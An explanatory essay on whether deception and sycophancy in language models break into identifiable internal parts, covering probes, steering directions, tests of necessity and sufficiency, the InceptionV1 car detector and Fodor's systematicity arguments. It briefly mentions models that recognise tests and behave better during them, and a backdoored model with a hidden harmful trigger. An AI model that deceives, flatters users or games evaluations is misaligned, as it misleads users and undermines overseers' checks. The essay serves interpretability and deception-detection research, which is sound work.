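# Whether concepts such as deception and sycophancy in language models can be broken down into identifiable parts

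## What it would mean for deception or sycophancy to have parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Researchers look for structure in the numbers that a trained network computes, and they change those numbers to see what effect this has. Some of their best-known results concern networks that classify photographs, where a detector for cars turned out to combine detectors for wheels, windows and bodywork. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can mislead and flatter the people they talk to. Deception and sycophancy are less tangible than cars, and it is an open question whether a model's handling of them can also be broken down into simpler parts.

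Identifying the parts of deception could help developers check models for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why testing a model's behaviour is not enough. The most awkward is that a model can recognise a test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Behavioural tests also cannot confirm that a model lacks a capability, only that it has one. Suppose, however, that a model cannot deceive anyone without representing what its listener believes. A developer could then search the model's internal state for that representation and rule out deception wherever it was absent, however suspicious the text looked.

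Sycophancy is a less urgent case than deception because developers can measure it from behaviour and train against it, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. It is also a convenient place to start, because anyone who claims to have found its parts can check that claim against measured behaviour.

As working definitions, deception means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome, and sycophancy means giving users the agreement or praise they want when the facts or the quality of their work do not support it.

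The definition of deception follows Smith and colleagues, who mean it to exclude honest errors. It is close to the standard view in philosophy, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes as requiring a false belief in the victim and an intention in the deceiver. Deception differs from lying because it doesn't require words, as when a footballer feints. Experimenters often measure sycophancy by asking a question, pushing back on the model's answer with something like "are you sure?", and counting how often the model changes it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) uses pushback of this kind.

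### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The list has thousands of entries in current models, but a simplified example with three entries is (2, 1, 5).

A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers, written as a list of the same length. Researchers measure how strongly an activation matches a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation above scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0.

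A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or the user sounding upset. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the network's activation space, with activations further along that direction indicating a stronger presence of the property. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent some concepts (the weak form) or all concepts (the strong form) in this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites work showing that the strong form is false for some models.

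The most common way to find a direction is to take the difference in means. Researchers collect activations from text with the behaviour and text without it, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. In one version in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a reply that gives way to the user opens with "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", and its partner opens with "I disagree". If the first group averages (4, 5, 1) and the second (1, 1, 1), the difference is (3, 4, 0). Scaled to length 1, this is the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from before. The direction found with these opening phrases steered the model better than two alternatives found without them, but it may represent apologising rather than giving way.

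A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The simplest kind uses a direction and a cut-off. In the example, the two groups have average scores of 6.4 and 1.4, so a sensible cut-off is 3.9, and the activation (2, 1, 5), which scores 2.0, is classified as holding firm. Probes are usually judged by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.0.

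Steering means adding a direction to the activation, or removing it, while the model runs. Adding twice the example direction turns (2, 1, 5) into (3.2, 2.6, 5), which scores 4.0 and crosses the probe's cut-off. Subtracting the same amount gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), which scores zero. If the direction governs sycophancy, steering should change the model's replies. According to *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), adding a large amount of the direction should make the model give way more often and lower the accuracy of its second answer, and subtracting the direction should do the reverse.

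The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose the second number in the example varies widely within both groups for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. A good probe would then give it little weight, even though the groups differ on it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in three models, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. An accurate probe for sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism that produces sycophancy.

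### Three things that "decompose" can mean

A direction can be written as a sum of other directions in endlessly many ways, so writing a concept's direction as a sum doesn't show that the concept has parts. For example, one way to write (0.6, 0.8, 0) is as 0.6 times (1, 0, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1, 0). Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tools for choosing one of these sums. Williams and colleagues add, from the philosophy of science, that complex systems rarely have a single correct breakdown. A biologist can divide an animal into organs or into cells, and neither division is the true one. Williams and colleagues would judge a breakdown by how well it supports prediction and intervention. This standard is useful, but applying it requires some clarity about which kind of breakdown is meant, and people use the word for at least three kinds.

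A square has four straight sides of equal length and four right angles. Each condition is necessary, since a figure without equal sides may be an oblong and one without right angles may be a rhombus. Listing the conditions is informative because they can also occur separately, in figures that are not squares.

The concept of a vehicle divides differently, into kinds such as cars, boats and bicycles. A thing needs to be only one of these to be a vehicle, so we wouldn't expect to find one kind inside another.

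A healthy diet is a third case. Vegetables, fibre, little salt and moderate portions all count towards it, but a person can make up for doing worse on one by doing better on another. The question is how much each contributes, and there may be no sharp line between healthy and unhealthy diets.

The square and the diet both have parts, meaning simpler elements that combine by a rule we can state to make up the concept. The rule is "and" for the square and something like a weighted sum for the diet. A bicycle, however, is a kind of vehicle, not a part of the concept of a vehicle. The difference between parts and kinds matters to anyone who experiments on a model or wants to monitor one.

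| How the concept breaks down | Everyday case | Take one element away | To rule the concept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts, all required | Square | The concept disappears | Show that one part is missing |
| Kinds, one is enough | Vehicle | Only that kind disappears | Show that every kind is missing |
| Parts that add up by degrees | Healthy diet | The concept weakens | Show that the total is too low |

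The developer who hoped to rule out deception by finding that one representation was missing assumed that deception, like a square, has parts it can't do without. If deception is instead like a vehicle, which can be built in different ways, the model may be able to deceive without that representation.

Experimental results are easy to misclassify. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, a 2025 study, found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

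*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that steering a model along the first of these directions increased sycophantic agreement without changing the other two behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) likewise varies sycophancy along three dimensions that it treats as mechanistically distinct. Results like these suggest that there are different kinds of sycophancy, but they don't show whether sycophantic agreement itself has parts, or what those parts would be.

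A definition with several clauses does not guarantee parts either. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the internal pattern that does the representing) from its content (what the pattern stands for). The two can differ in complexity. The word "square" stands for something with several conditions, yet no piece of the word stands for the right angles. Similarly, a model could have one undivided direction for deception, although philosophers need two or three clauses to define it. Experiments are needed to find out whether the pattern inside the network has parts.

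### Four tests for parts

The field has no agreed standard for such experiments. Barez and colleagues criticize hand-picked examples and missing baselines, and they propose their own measures. The four tests below draw on those measures and on how researchers dispute one another's results. They are meant for the present question and are not an established protocol.

The first test is whether researchers can find a proposed part independently of the whole concept. If sycophancy includes a representation of the user's opinion, for example, researchers should be able to find that representation in text that isn't sycophantic, such as the model's summaries of what a user thinks. The proposed part passes if the direction found in those summaries also tracks the user's opinion in sycophantic replies. It fails if the direction appears only when researchers train on sycophantic examples, since they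 may have found sycophancy as a whole rather than a part of it.

A direction that works across two settings is poor evidence for a part if almost any direction would also work, so it should be compared with random directions. Barez and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied a model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They built a direction from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The direction detected the triggered state with an AUC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers attributed this to triggered and ordinary activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

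A researcher who knows the scores of the parts and the rule for combining them should also be able to predict in which new conversations the model will be sycophantic. If the rule is "and", a conversation with only one of two parts should show no sycophancy. Frequent exceptions would mean that the list of parts is incomplete or the rule is wrong.

In a harder version of this test, researchers intervene on the model. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as the share of a behaviour that survives when only the chosen components run normally and everything else receives neutral values. If a model gives way to users in 80 of 100 conversations, and in 56 when only the supposed parts run normally, sufficiency is 56/80, or 0.7. A score of 1 is rare even for simpler behaviours. According to the same survey, a circuit (a set of components and the connections through which they produce a result)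 typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe a stricter check, in which researchers build replacement components from their explanation and see whether the network still works.

The third test is removal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, states that if a feature is causal, changing it should change behaviour predictably. This test measures necessity, the share of the behaviour that disappears. If the model that gave way 80 times gives way only 20 times after the removal, necessity is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. The result needed to pass depends on the rule. Removing a required part should abolish the behaviour, while removing one contribution among several should only reduce it. A random removal of the same size should reduce the behaviour much less.

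A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a success. Networks often carry the same information in more than one place, so a behaviour that survives the removal may depend on another copy. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the model never used the information just because the result did not change.

The last test is whether a proposed part plays the same role in other concepts, as right angles do in oblongs. For example, a representation of the user's opinion should also affect how the model summarises an argument or writes a rebuttal. If it is active only in sycophantic replies, it fails the test, because it then looks like a component of one special-purpose mechanism. A general reason to expect some reuse is the hypothesis that networks cope with new cases by sharing computation between them, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as a fundamental hypothesis of deep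 learning.

The removal test is harder to interpret when several concepts reuse the same part. Researchers normally want an intervention to be specific, and Barez and colleagues measure this as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. If a removal cuts sycophantic agreement by 60 points, justified agreement by 30 and accuracy on unrelated questions by 10, specificity is 60/100, or 0.6. That is a poor result for a direction that supposedly represents only sycophancy, but it may be the right one for a part, because removing a part that several concepts share should affect all of them.

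*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering against a sycophancy direction, computed from agreement and disagreement, also reduced the model's agreement with correct statements, so the direction failed as a direction for sycophancy. The result is compatible with the idea that the direction represents agreement in general, and that agreement is one part of sycophancy. To support that idea, however, a researcher would have to predict the side effects in advance and then find the other parts.

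### Four possible answers

We can use these tests to compare four answers. The first is that the concept is built from simpler parts, all of which the network represents and some of which it uses elsewhere. The second is that the concept has its own direction, and a high score on it means that the model is deceiving or flattering someone. The third is that the word covers several separate mechanisms, so a probe for one may miss the others. The fourth is that the behaviour emerges from the computation as a whole. The representation is then tacit, meaning that it shows in what the system does but is not stored in any one identifiable part.

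Smith and colleagues touch on all of these possibilities when they consider what a deception detector could detect. They say the easiest case would be a single feature that is active whenever the model deceives. They also allow for a collection of features or circuits, and for tacit representation. For simpler forms of deception, which resemble a trained reflex more than a plan, they expect separate mechanisms with no universal core.

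More than one of these answers can be true at once. Sycophancy might come in two kinds, one with parts and one with a direction of its own. Redundancy also makes the answers harder to distinguish. If a network implements the same state in three slightly different ways, depending on how a question is phrased, a removal experiment will give much the same results as it would on a network with three kinds of sycophancy. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to compare what the three mechanisms respond to and what they do. The answer for deception may well differ from the answer for sycophancy.

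## The comparison case of a car built from wheels, windows and bodywork

The standard example of a concept built from parts is a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how the network detects cars in their essay *Zoom In*. The essay proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weighted connections join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called all three claims speculative, and the car detector was one of three examples they gave to support the claim about circuits.

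### How the network detects a car

A neuron in InceptionV1 computes one number for each position in the image. It takes the outputs of the previous layer's neurons in a small patch around that position, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the output is zero. Each position in the patch has its own weight, so the same input can raise the total in one place and lower it in another.

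The car neuron is in a layer somewhat past the middle of the network. In the layer before it, one neuron responds to windows, one to wheels and one to bodywork. The weights from the window neuron are positive at the top of the patch and negative at the bottom, and the wheel neuron's are the reverse. The weights from the bodywork neuron are positive, especially towards the bottom.

A simplified version with invented weights and only two positions shows the effect:

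| Input | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |
| Bodywork | +0.5 | +1 |

An upright car, with windows above and bodywork and wheels below, scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The same car upside down scores −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so the output is zero. The detector therefore responds to how the parts are arranged, and a jumble of car parts would score lower than an upright car.

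Neurons also add a fixed offset to the total, which affects whether a part is required. With no offset, a car without wheels still scores 3, so each part adds to the score but none is required, as in the healthy diet. With an offset of −3, the complete car scores 2, and a car without wheels or without windows scores zero. Wheels and windows are then required, like the sides of a square, while the bodywork remains optional.

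InceptionV1 also divides a concept into kinds. It detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways, which suppress each other, and later neurons respond to either orientation. Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network could have detected dog heads with a neuron that ignored the positions of the eyes and snout.

Most of the checking in *Zoom In* concerns curve detectors, neurons in an earlier layer that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues generated images to maximise these neurons' outputs and got curves. They also found curves in the photographs that activated the neurons most, and tested the neurons on drawn curves and rotated photographs. They worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, found that later neurons use this output to detect circles and spirals, and set the weights by hand to build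 a copy that behaved much like the original. For the car, they reported only a reading of the weights.

### What later work on the same network changed

In the layer after the car neuron, Olah and colleagues saw the car signal spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They called this superposition: a network stores a feature across neurons that are also used for other features. This requires fewer neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

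Cammarata, who co-wrote the earlier essay, withdrew this interpretation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he writes that no later neuron reads the supposedly hidden combination back out, and that ordinary generalisation explains the pattern. A Chinese news report on the new essay, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, and that the signal then divides into a circuit for cars and a circuit for dogs. According to the report, the method for generating images had kept producing dogs because the training photographs include far more dogs than cars.

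This correction doesn't affect the wheels and windows. If it is right, it also gives a good example of a reusable part, because both dogs and cars can face the camera. But researchers took six years to discover that the part was mislabeled, even though the network is one of the most closely studied in the field.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and critics have challenged its wider claim that most neurons in modern networks are understandable. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a 2026 news report, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work. Neither objection is specifically about the dog neurons.

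Other work has made the number of parts less clear. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones separate neurons responded to specific kinds. Even the curve detectors are hard to count. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and found detectors for angles that no single neuron covered. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) then used a tool that lets one feature occupy several dimensions, and recovered all the angles as one continuous structure. The neurons and the autoencoder's directions had each shown fragments of that structure.

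Networks may represent whole objects in a similar way. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a rabbit feature that occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. In that case the ears and face are real parts, but they are regions within one feature rather than separate directions that the network adds together.

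### How the car detector does on the four tests

The car detector does fairly well on independence. The wheel and window neurons are separate units in an earlier layer, and researchers can identify them from the images that activate them, without looking at the car neuron. Wheels in photographs are usually attached to vehicles, though, so a neuron that seems to respond to wheels might actually respond to the undersides of cars. Testing it on pictures of loose wheels would help settle this small doubt.

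It is harder to judge how well this breakdown predicts the car neuron's behavior. The weights imply that an upside-down car should activate the neuron only weakly, which can be tested. However, it has hundreds of inputs, and *Zoom In* gives no figure for how much of the neuron's output comes from the wheel, window and bodywork inputs. The evidence for curve detectors is much stronger. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers and produced working curve detectors.

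*Zoom In* reports no removal experiment for the car, such as switching off the wheel neuron and measuring how much the car neuron's output falls. Olah's slides report one for animals. Without the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This shows that the detector matters. But we would expect the same result from removing one kind of head, so we learn little about parts from it.

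A wheel neuron probably also helps detect buses and bicycles, but this is undocumented, since Olah and colleagues traced this sort of reuse for curves and not for wheels. The car detector therefore clearly passes one of the four tests and has not failed the others. Its fame owes more to being easy to understand than to thorough testing.

### Whether classifiers rely on parts at all

A network can contain a car detector and still classify most photographs of cars using other features. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues made images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly saw a cat, whereas standard classifiers tended to label it an elephant. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models* (2019), Brendel and Bethge built a classifier that reached high accuracy by scoring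 small patches of an image separately and adding up the scores, without using the patches' positions.

These results challenge the car example in different ways. If the network classifies images by texture, it may not need to detect the shape of a wheel. If loose patches are enough, it may use parts but rely little on their arrangement, such as windows being above wheels.

There is good evidence that InceptionV1 computes shape. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, reports that the curve neurons respond the same way whatever the brightness, texture or colour. In his slides, Olah considers whether a supposed dog-head neuron might really respond to a snout or to a fur texture found only on heads. The image generated to maximise the neuron's output contained eyes, snout and fur in a head-like arrangement, which counts against both alternatives. This evidence doesn't establish how much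 the final classification depends on shape. To find out, researchers would have to remove the shape detectors, or scramble the parts, and measure the loss of accuracy.

Vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, are more like language models because they cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) describes one that passes information between patches through a small set of extra tokens called registers. The model had no labels for parts, but each register came to cover a region resembling one, such as a head or a wing, and the registers behaved consistently across related categories. On five benchmarks for outlining objects, the model beat earlier methods by an average of 12 points on a standard measure of overlap. These results show that a transformer can learn parts, but ordinary transformers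 may not, because the designers of this one used a small set of registers to encourage it to learn them.

Transformers also make parts harder to isolate, because each image patch's activation soon contains information from the others. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) discusses classifiers whose answers are explained by highlighting part of the image. It cites findings that the highlighted region may not be what the model used, and that changing only the pixels outside the region can change the part's score.

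*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tests whether models can identify parts such as a horse's tail from patches of an image, and notes that some parts may be impossible to identify without the object they belong to. For example, a model might recognise a brown strip as a tail only once it has recognised the horse. This is a problem for the independence test, which assumes that a part can be found without the whole.

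### Adding "white bird" to "small bird"

If two simple concepts combine as parts, a weighted sum of their directions should give the direction for the compound concept. Stein, Naik and colleagues tested this in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They extracted directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The directions for "white bird" and "small bird" each picked out suitable photographs, but their sum did not pick out small white birds.

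To measure the problem, Stein and colleagues trained a simple model to predict each compound from the scores of its two components. They compared several sources of directions on images of coloured shapes, photographs of birds, and true and false statements on three topics. For the statements, they used activations from the language model Llama 2. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Source of the directions | Coloured shapes | Birds | Statements |
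|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Stein and colleagues' method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random directions | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The labelled averages did best on the birds, so CLIP represents colour and size in a form that combines reasonably well, and much of the failure comes from the extraction method. Stein and colleagues noticed that directions for different attributes, such as colour and shape, are close to perpendicular, while those for two colours are not. They designed their method to follow this pattern. It reconstructed the original activations better than PCA did but scored no higher on the bird compounds.

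Scores were lowest for the statements, which are the closest of the three to deception. PCA did barely better than random directions there, and the labelled averages reached only 0.625. A direction can also detect its own concept well but combine poorly with others. One method separated the coloured shapes with an average AUC of 0.907 but scored 0.780 on their compounds. Accurate probes for the supposed parts of deception would therefore not show that those parts together make up deception.

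### What visual parts have that deception may lack

A wheel occupies a particular part of an image, and Olah and colleagues could read the car circuit because its weights form a grid whose top corresponds to the top of the image. An intention to mislead can't be located in a sentence this way. It may affect every word of a reply, including words that an honest reply would also contain.

Researchers can also show a wheel alone, by cropping it from a photograph or drawing it at any angle, or delete it from a car and leave everything else unchanged. *Keeping Parts Honest* mentions synthetic objects with removable parts, which let researchers compare a model's explanation with the known answer. It is much harder to write a text that contains an intention to deceive and nothing else, and describing someone's intention to deceive is different from writing with that intention.

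People also largely agree on the parts of a car or a horse. The dataset behind the horse's-tail experiment labels 194 types of part across 16 types of object, pixel by pixel. No such list exists for deception, and the labelled averages that combined best in Stein and colleagues' experiment require one.

An agreed list matters less than the other two advantages, because networks also use parts that nobody thought to list. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blurred areas on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. This unexpected detector puzzled them at first, but they worked out what it did by drawing test images and varying them. If deception in a language model is made of equally unfamiliar parts, researchers will need some equivalent of those drawings to recognise the parts.

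## The argument from systematicity

Nobody can crop an intention to deceive out of a sentence as they would crop a wheel out of a photograph. Philosophers of mind have a way of arguing for parts that doesn't depend on seeing them. They look at which thoughts a mind is able to have and work back to what those thoughts must consist of. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, who aimed it at neural networks. With capitals naming concepts, as is usual in this literature, it runs as follows:

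1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so something about the way minds represent things must explain it.
3. The best explanation is that both thoughts contain the same constituents (JOHN, LOVES, THE GIRL) in different arrangements, and that each constituent means roughly the same in both.
4. So thoughts have constituents, and minds reuse them from one thought to the next.

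Fodor and Pylyshyn then argued that the networks of the 1980s represent things without constituents. They concluded that the mind cannot be such a network, unless the network is merely the hardware that runs a system of symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first premise by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also prepared to bet that any animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

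A "constituent", in the strict sense used here, is literally part of the expression it belongs to. In a conventional computer, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", and the machine can infer A by copying out that part. A simple network might instead have one unit for A&B and another for A, with the first activating the second. It draws the same inference, but the A&B unit has no A inside it. Only the unit's label is complex. The same is true of features in language models, which researchers often label with several words.

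### Replies on behalf of networks

If a network combines concepts by adding their directions, the sum doesn't record who did what. If (1, 0) stands for Ann and (0, 1) for Bob, the sum is (1, 1) whichever of them deceived the other. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky proposed using the tensor product, which ties each item to a role before adding. It does this by multiplying every number in the item's list by every number in the role's list. If (1, 0) also stands for the role of deceiver and (0, 1) for the role of victim, Ann as deceiver becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and Bob as victim becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). With the roles swapped, the total is (0, 1, 1, 0). The totals differ even though both combine the same two people and two roles. The method also works when each person or role is represented by a pattern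 across many units.

Fodor rejected this in a 1990 paper with Brian McLaughlin. They argued that a process can respond to the structure of a representation only if the constituents are actually present as separate pieces. Fodor returned to the dispute in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) gives two answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The first is that their argument proves too much. Everyone agrees that a network can run a symbol-processing program. Such a network would have constituents, but their argument makes no exception for it and so implies that it has none. Chalmers thinks their mistake was to treat a pattern over many units as one big unit.

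His other answer was an experiment. He trained a network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into lists of 13 numbers. Five names and five verbs gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network then learned to turn the list for an active sentence directly into the list for its passive counterpart, without unpacking either into words. After training on 75 pairs, it transformed all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, and a network trained to turn passives into actives did equally well. So a network can respond to the structure of a sentence even when the list of numbers representing it doesn't contain the words as separate pieces.

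Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated this kind of answer and objected that a network may turn out systematic but could just as well not, whereas it should be a law that minds are systematic. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. A theory has to explain why normal development produces systematic minds, and he conceded that nobody had such an explanation for networks. His objection still allows for real differences between networks. *Systematicity*, which compared networks with human subjects, found that two widely used types generalised less well than people, while networks built on tensor products overcame this limitation.

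More recent critics question the inference from abilities to symbols. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) points out that premise 1 describes patterns in what people can think, which need not reflect a private language in the head. He draws on Gareth Evans, who held that someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy exercises the same ability twice. In a network, the reusable element could then be an operation it performs on different inputs, which a search for a stored direction might miss.

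These replies seriously weaken the claim that networks cannot think systematically, and modern language models have weakened it further. The replies do much less to weaken the idea that a systematic mind reuses something, since Smolensky's scheme reuses its ingredients and Evans's thinker reuses an ability.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

The argument infers what is inside a mind from what it can do. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) complain that machine-learning researchers often test behaviour and draw conclusions about internal representations. In an example they give from animal psychology, some experimenters believed that animals which matched one pair of identical shapes to another had grasped the relation "same". Later work showed that certain animals solved the task by reacting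 to how varied the items were.

Language benchmarks have had similar problems. One well-known test asks a model to translate commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and researchers found that simple modelling tricks could produce good scores on it. Low scores can mislead too. When researchers changed the format of another benchmark's required answers without changing their meaning, the same models did much better on sentences with unfamiliar structures.

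Vegner and colleagues recommend a scale that Robert Hadley devised in 1994. A system has weak systematicity if it can process new sentences in which each word occupies a grammatical position it also occupied in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to clauses inside other clauses. Strong systematicity also covers words in positions they never occupied in training. A model that had read about Bob only as a victim would need strong systematicity to understand "Bob deceives Ann". Chalmers's network almost certainly showed only weak systematicity, because the 75 training sentences, chosen at random from his 125, would normally include every name in every position.

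This makes the argument hard to apply to commercial language models, because their training text is so large, and usually so secret, that nobody can say which combinations are new to them. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to stay limited to models that researchers train themselves. Researchers have made progress with such models. Queloz describes a 2023 paper by Lake and Baroni, which reported that practice on many small learning problems had enabled a network to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. But researchers still have to examine a network's internal workings to find out whether its systematic behaviour comes from systematic representations.

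### Ann, Bob and the money

Suppose a language model is given "Ann deceives Bob about the money" and correctly answers that Bob has a false belief, that Ann wanted him to have it, and that it concerns the money. Given "Bob deceives Ann about the money", the model swaps Ann and Bob in the first two answers and keeps the third. It does equally well when the sentence is about Carol, Dan and a will.

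The model's success with sentences about deception is better explained by its using the same element for deceiving each time, together with some way of marking who deceives whom and about what, than by its having memorised each sentence as a whole. If it had memorised them, its success with one would give no reason to expect success with the next.

The model might instead have undivided features such as "Ann-as-deceiver" and "Bob-as-victim", and this simpler explanation needs to be ruled out first. Fodor and Pylyshyn noticed two weaknesses in this kind of scheme. "Ann-as-deceiver" is no more closely related to "Ann-as-victim" than to any other feature, so the scheme doesn't explain the swap. More general features like "Ann-as-agent" fail to distinguish some sentences that describe two events. For example, "Ann deceives Bob and Carol forgives Dan" has the same set of features as "Carol deceives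 Bob and Ann forgives Dan". Sentences with two events are therefore a better test than simple swaps.

Passing that test as well would show that DECEIVE is a reusable element of the model's thoughts, but not whether DECEIVE has parts of its own. Suppose two models both use Smolensky's scheme. The first represents deceiving with one undivided direction, D, and the second with three simpler directions, P, Q and R, which add up to D. The first model's thought contains D × (verb role). The second model's contains (P + Q + R) × (verb role) = P × (verb role) + Q × (verb role) + R × (verb role), which is the same total. Swapping Ann and Bob leaves this total unchanged in both models. Both models give the same answers to every question about who deceived whom, and no number of further swaps would distinguish them.

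Systematicity thus supports the view that DECEIVE is a part of thoughts, but it is not evidence about whether DECEIVE itself has parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew this distinction explicitly, arguing that even if being a cup is partly a matter of having a handle, HAS-A-HANDLE is not a constituent of CUP in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". They also observed that systematicity is a property of grammar and not of vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing what to call a deciduous conifer.

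### Why Fodor thought that most concepts have no parts

Fodor went further and held that most concepts expressed by a single word have no internal structure. He defends this view, called conceptual atomism, most fully in *Concepts* (1998). On his account, the concept DOG is about dogs because of how it is connected to dogs in the world, and its relations to concepts such as ANIMAL or PET are not part of what makes it the concept DOG.

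One of Fodor's reasons was that definitions fail. If a concept consisted of simpler concepts, we should be able to say which ones, but outside a few areas such as kinship and mathematics, almost every attempt runs into counterexamples. One of his examples was the verb "paint". It can't just mean covering something with paint, because an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders with paint without painting them. Adding that a person must do it on purpose isn't enough, because Michelangelo deliberately covered the tip of his brush with paint and wasn't painting his brush. Proposed definitions of deception have met counterexamples too.

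Definitions might exist in the mind even though nobody can state them. In *Against Definitions* (1980), Fodor, Garrett, Walker and Parkes tested for them by asking people how closely the words in a sentence were related. The answers reflected known differences in grammatical structure but gave no sign that readers expand "kill" into "cause to die".

Many psychologists had by then moved from definitions to prototypes. A prototype is a set of typical properties, and a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. A robin has more of the typical properties of a bird than a penguin does, but a penguin still counts as a bird, so a missing property is not a counterexample. Fodor objected that prototypes don't combine in a regular way. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is perhaps a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is not typical of either group. Yet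 anyone who has the concepts PET and FISH can think about pet fish, so concepts must combine regularly. Fodor concluded that concepts aren't prototypes. His argument used the need for reusable constituents of thought as a reason to deny that those constituents have internal structure.

Defenders of structure have good replies, and the best one on definitions comes from linguists such as Beth Levin and Steven Pinker, who study how verbs behave in groups. We can turn "Ann broke the vase" into "the vase broke", but we can't turn "Ann hit the vase" into "the vase hit". "Melt", "open" and "shatter" behave like "break", and all of them describe causing something to change state. A shared element of causing a change would explain the pattern, even if that element isn't a full definition. An atomist can answer that speakers know that breaking causes a change without this being part of the concept.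 That is possible, but the atomist then has to explain why grammar depends on this piece of knowledge and not on so many others.

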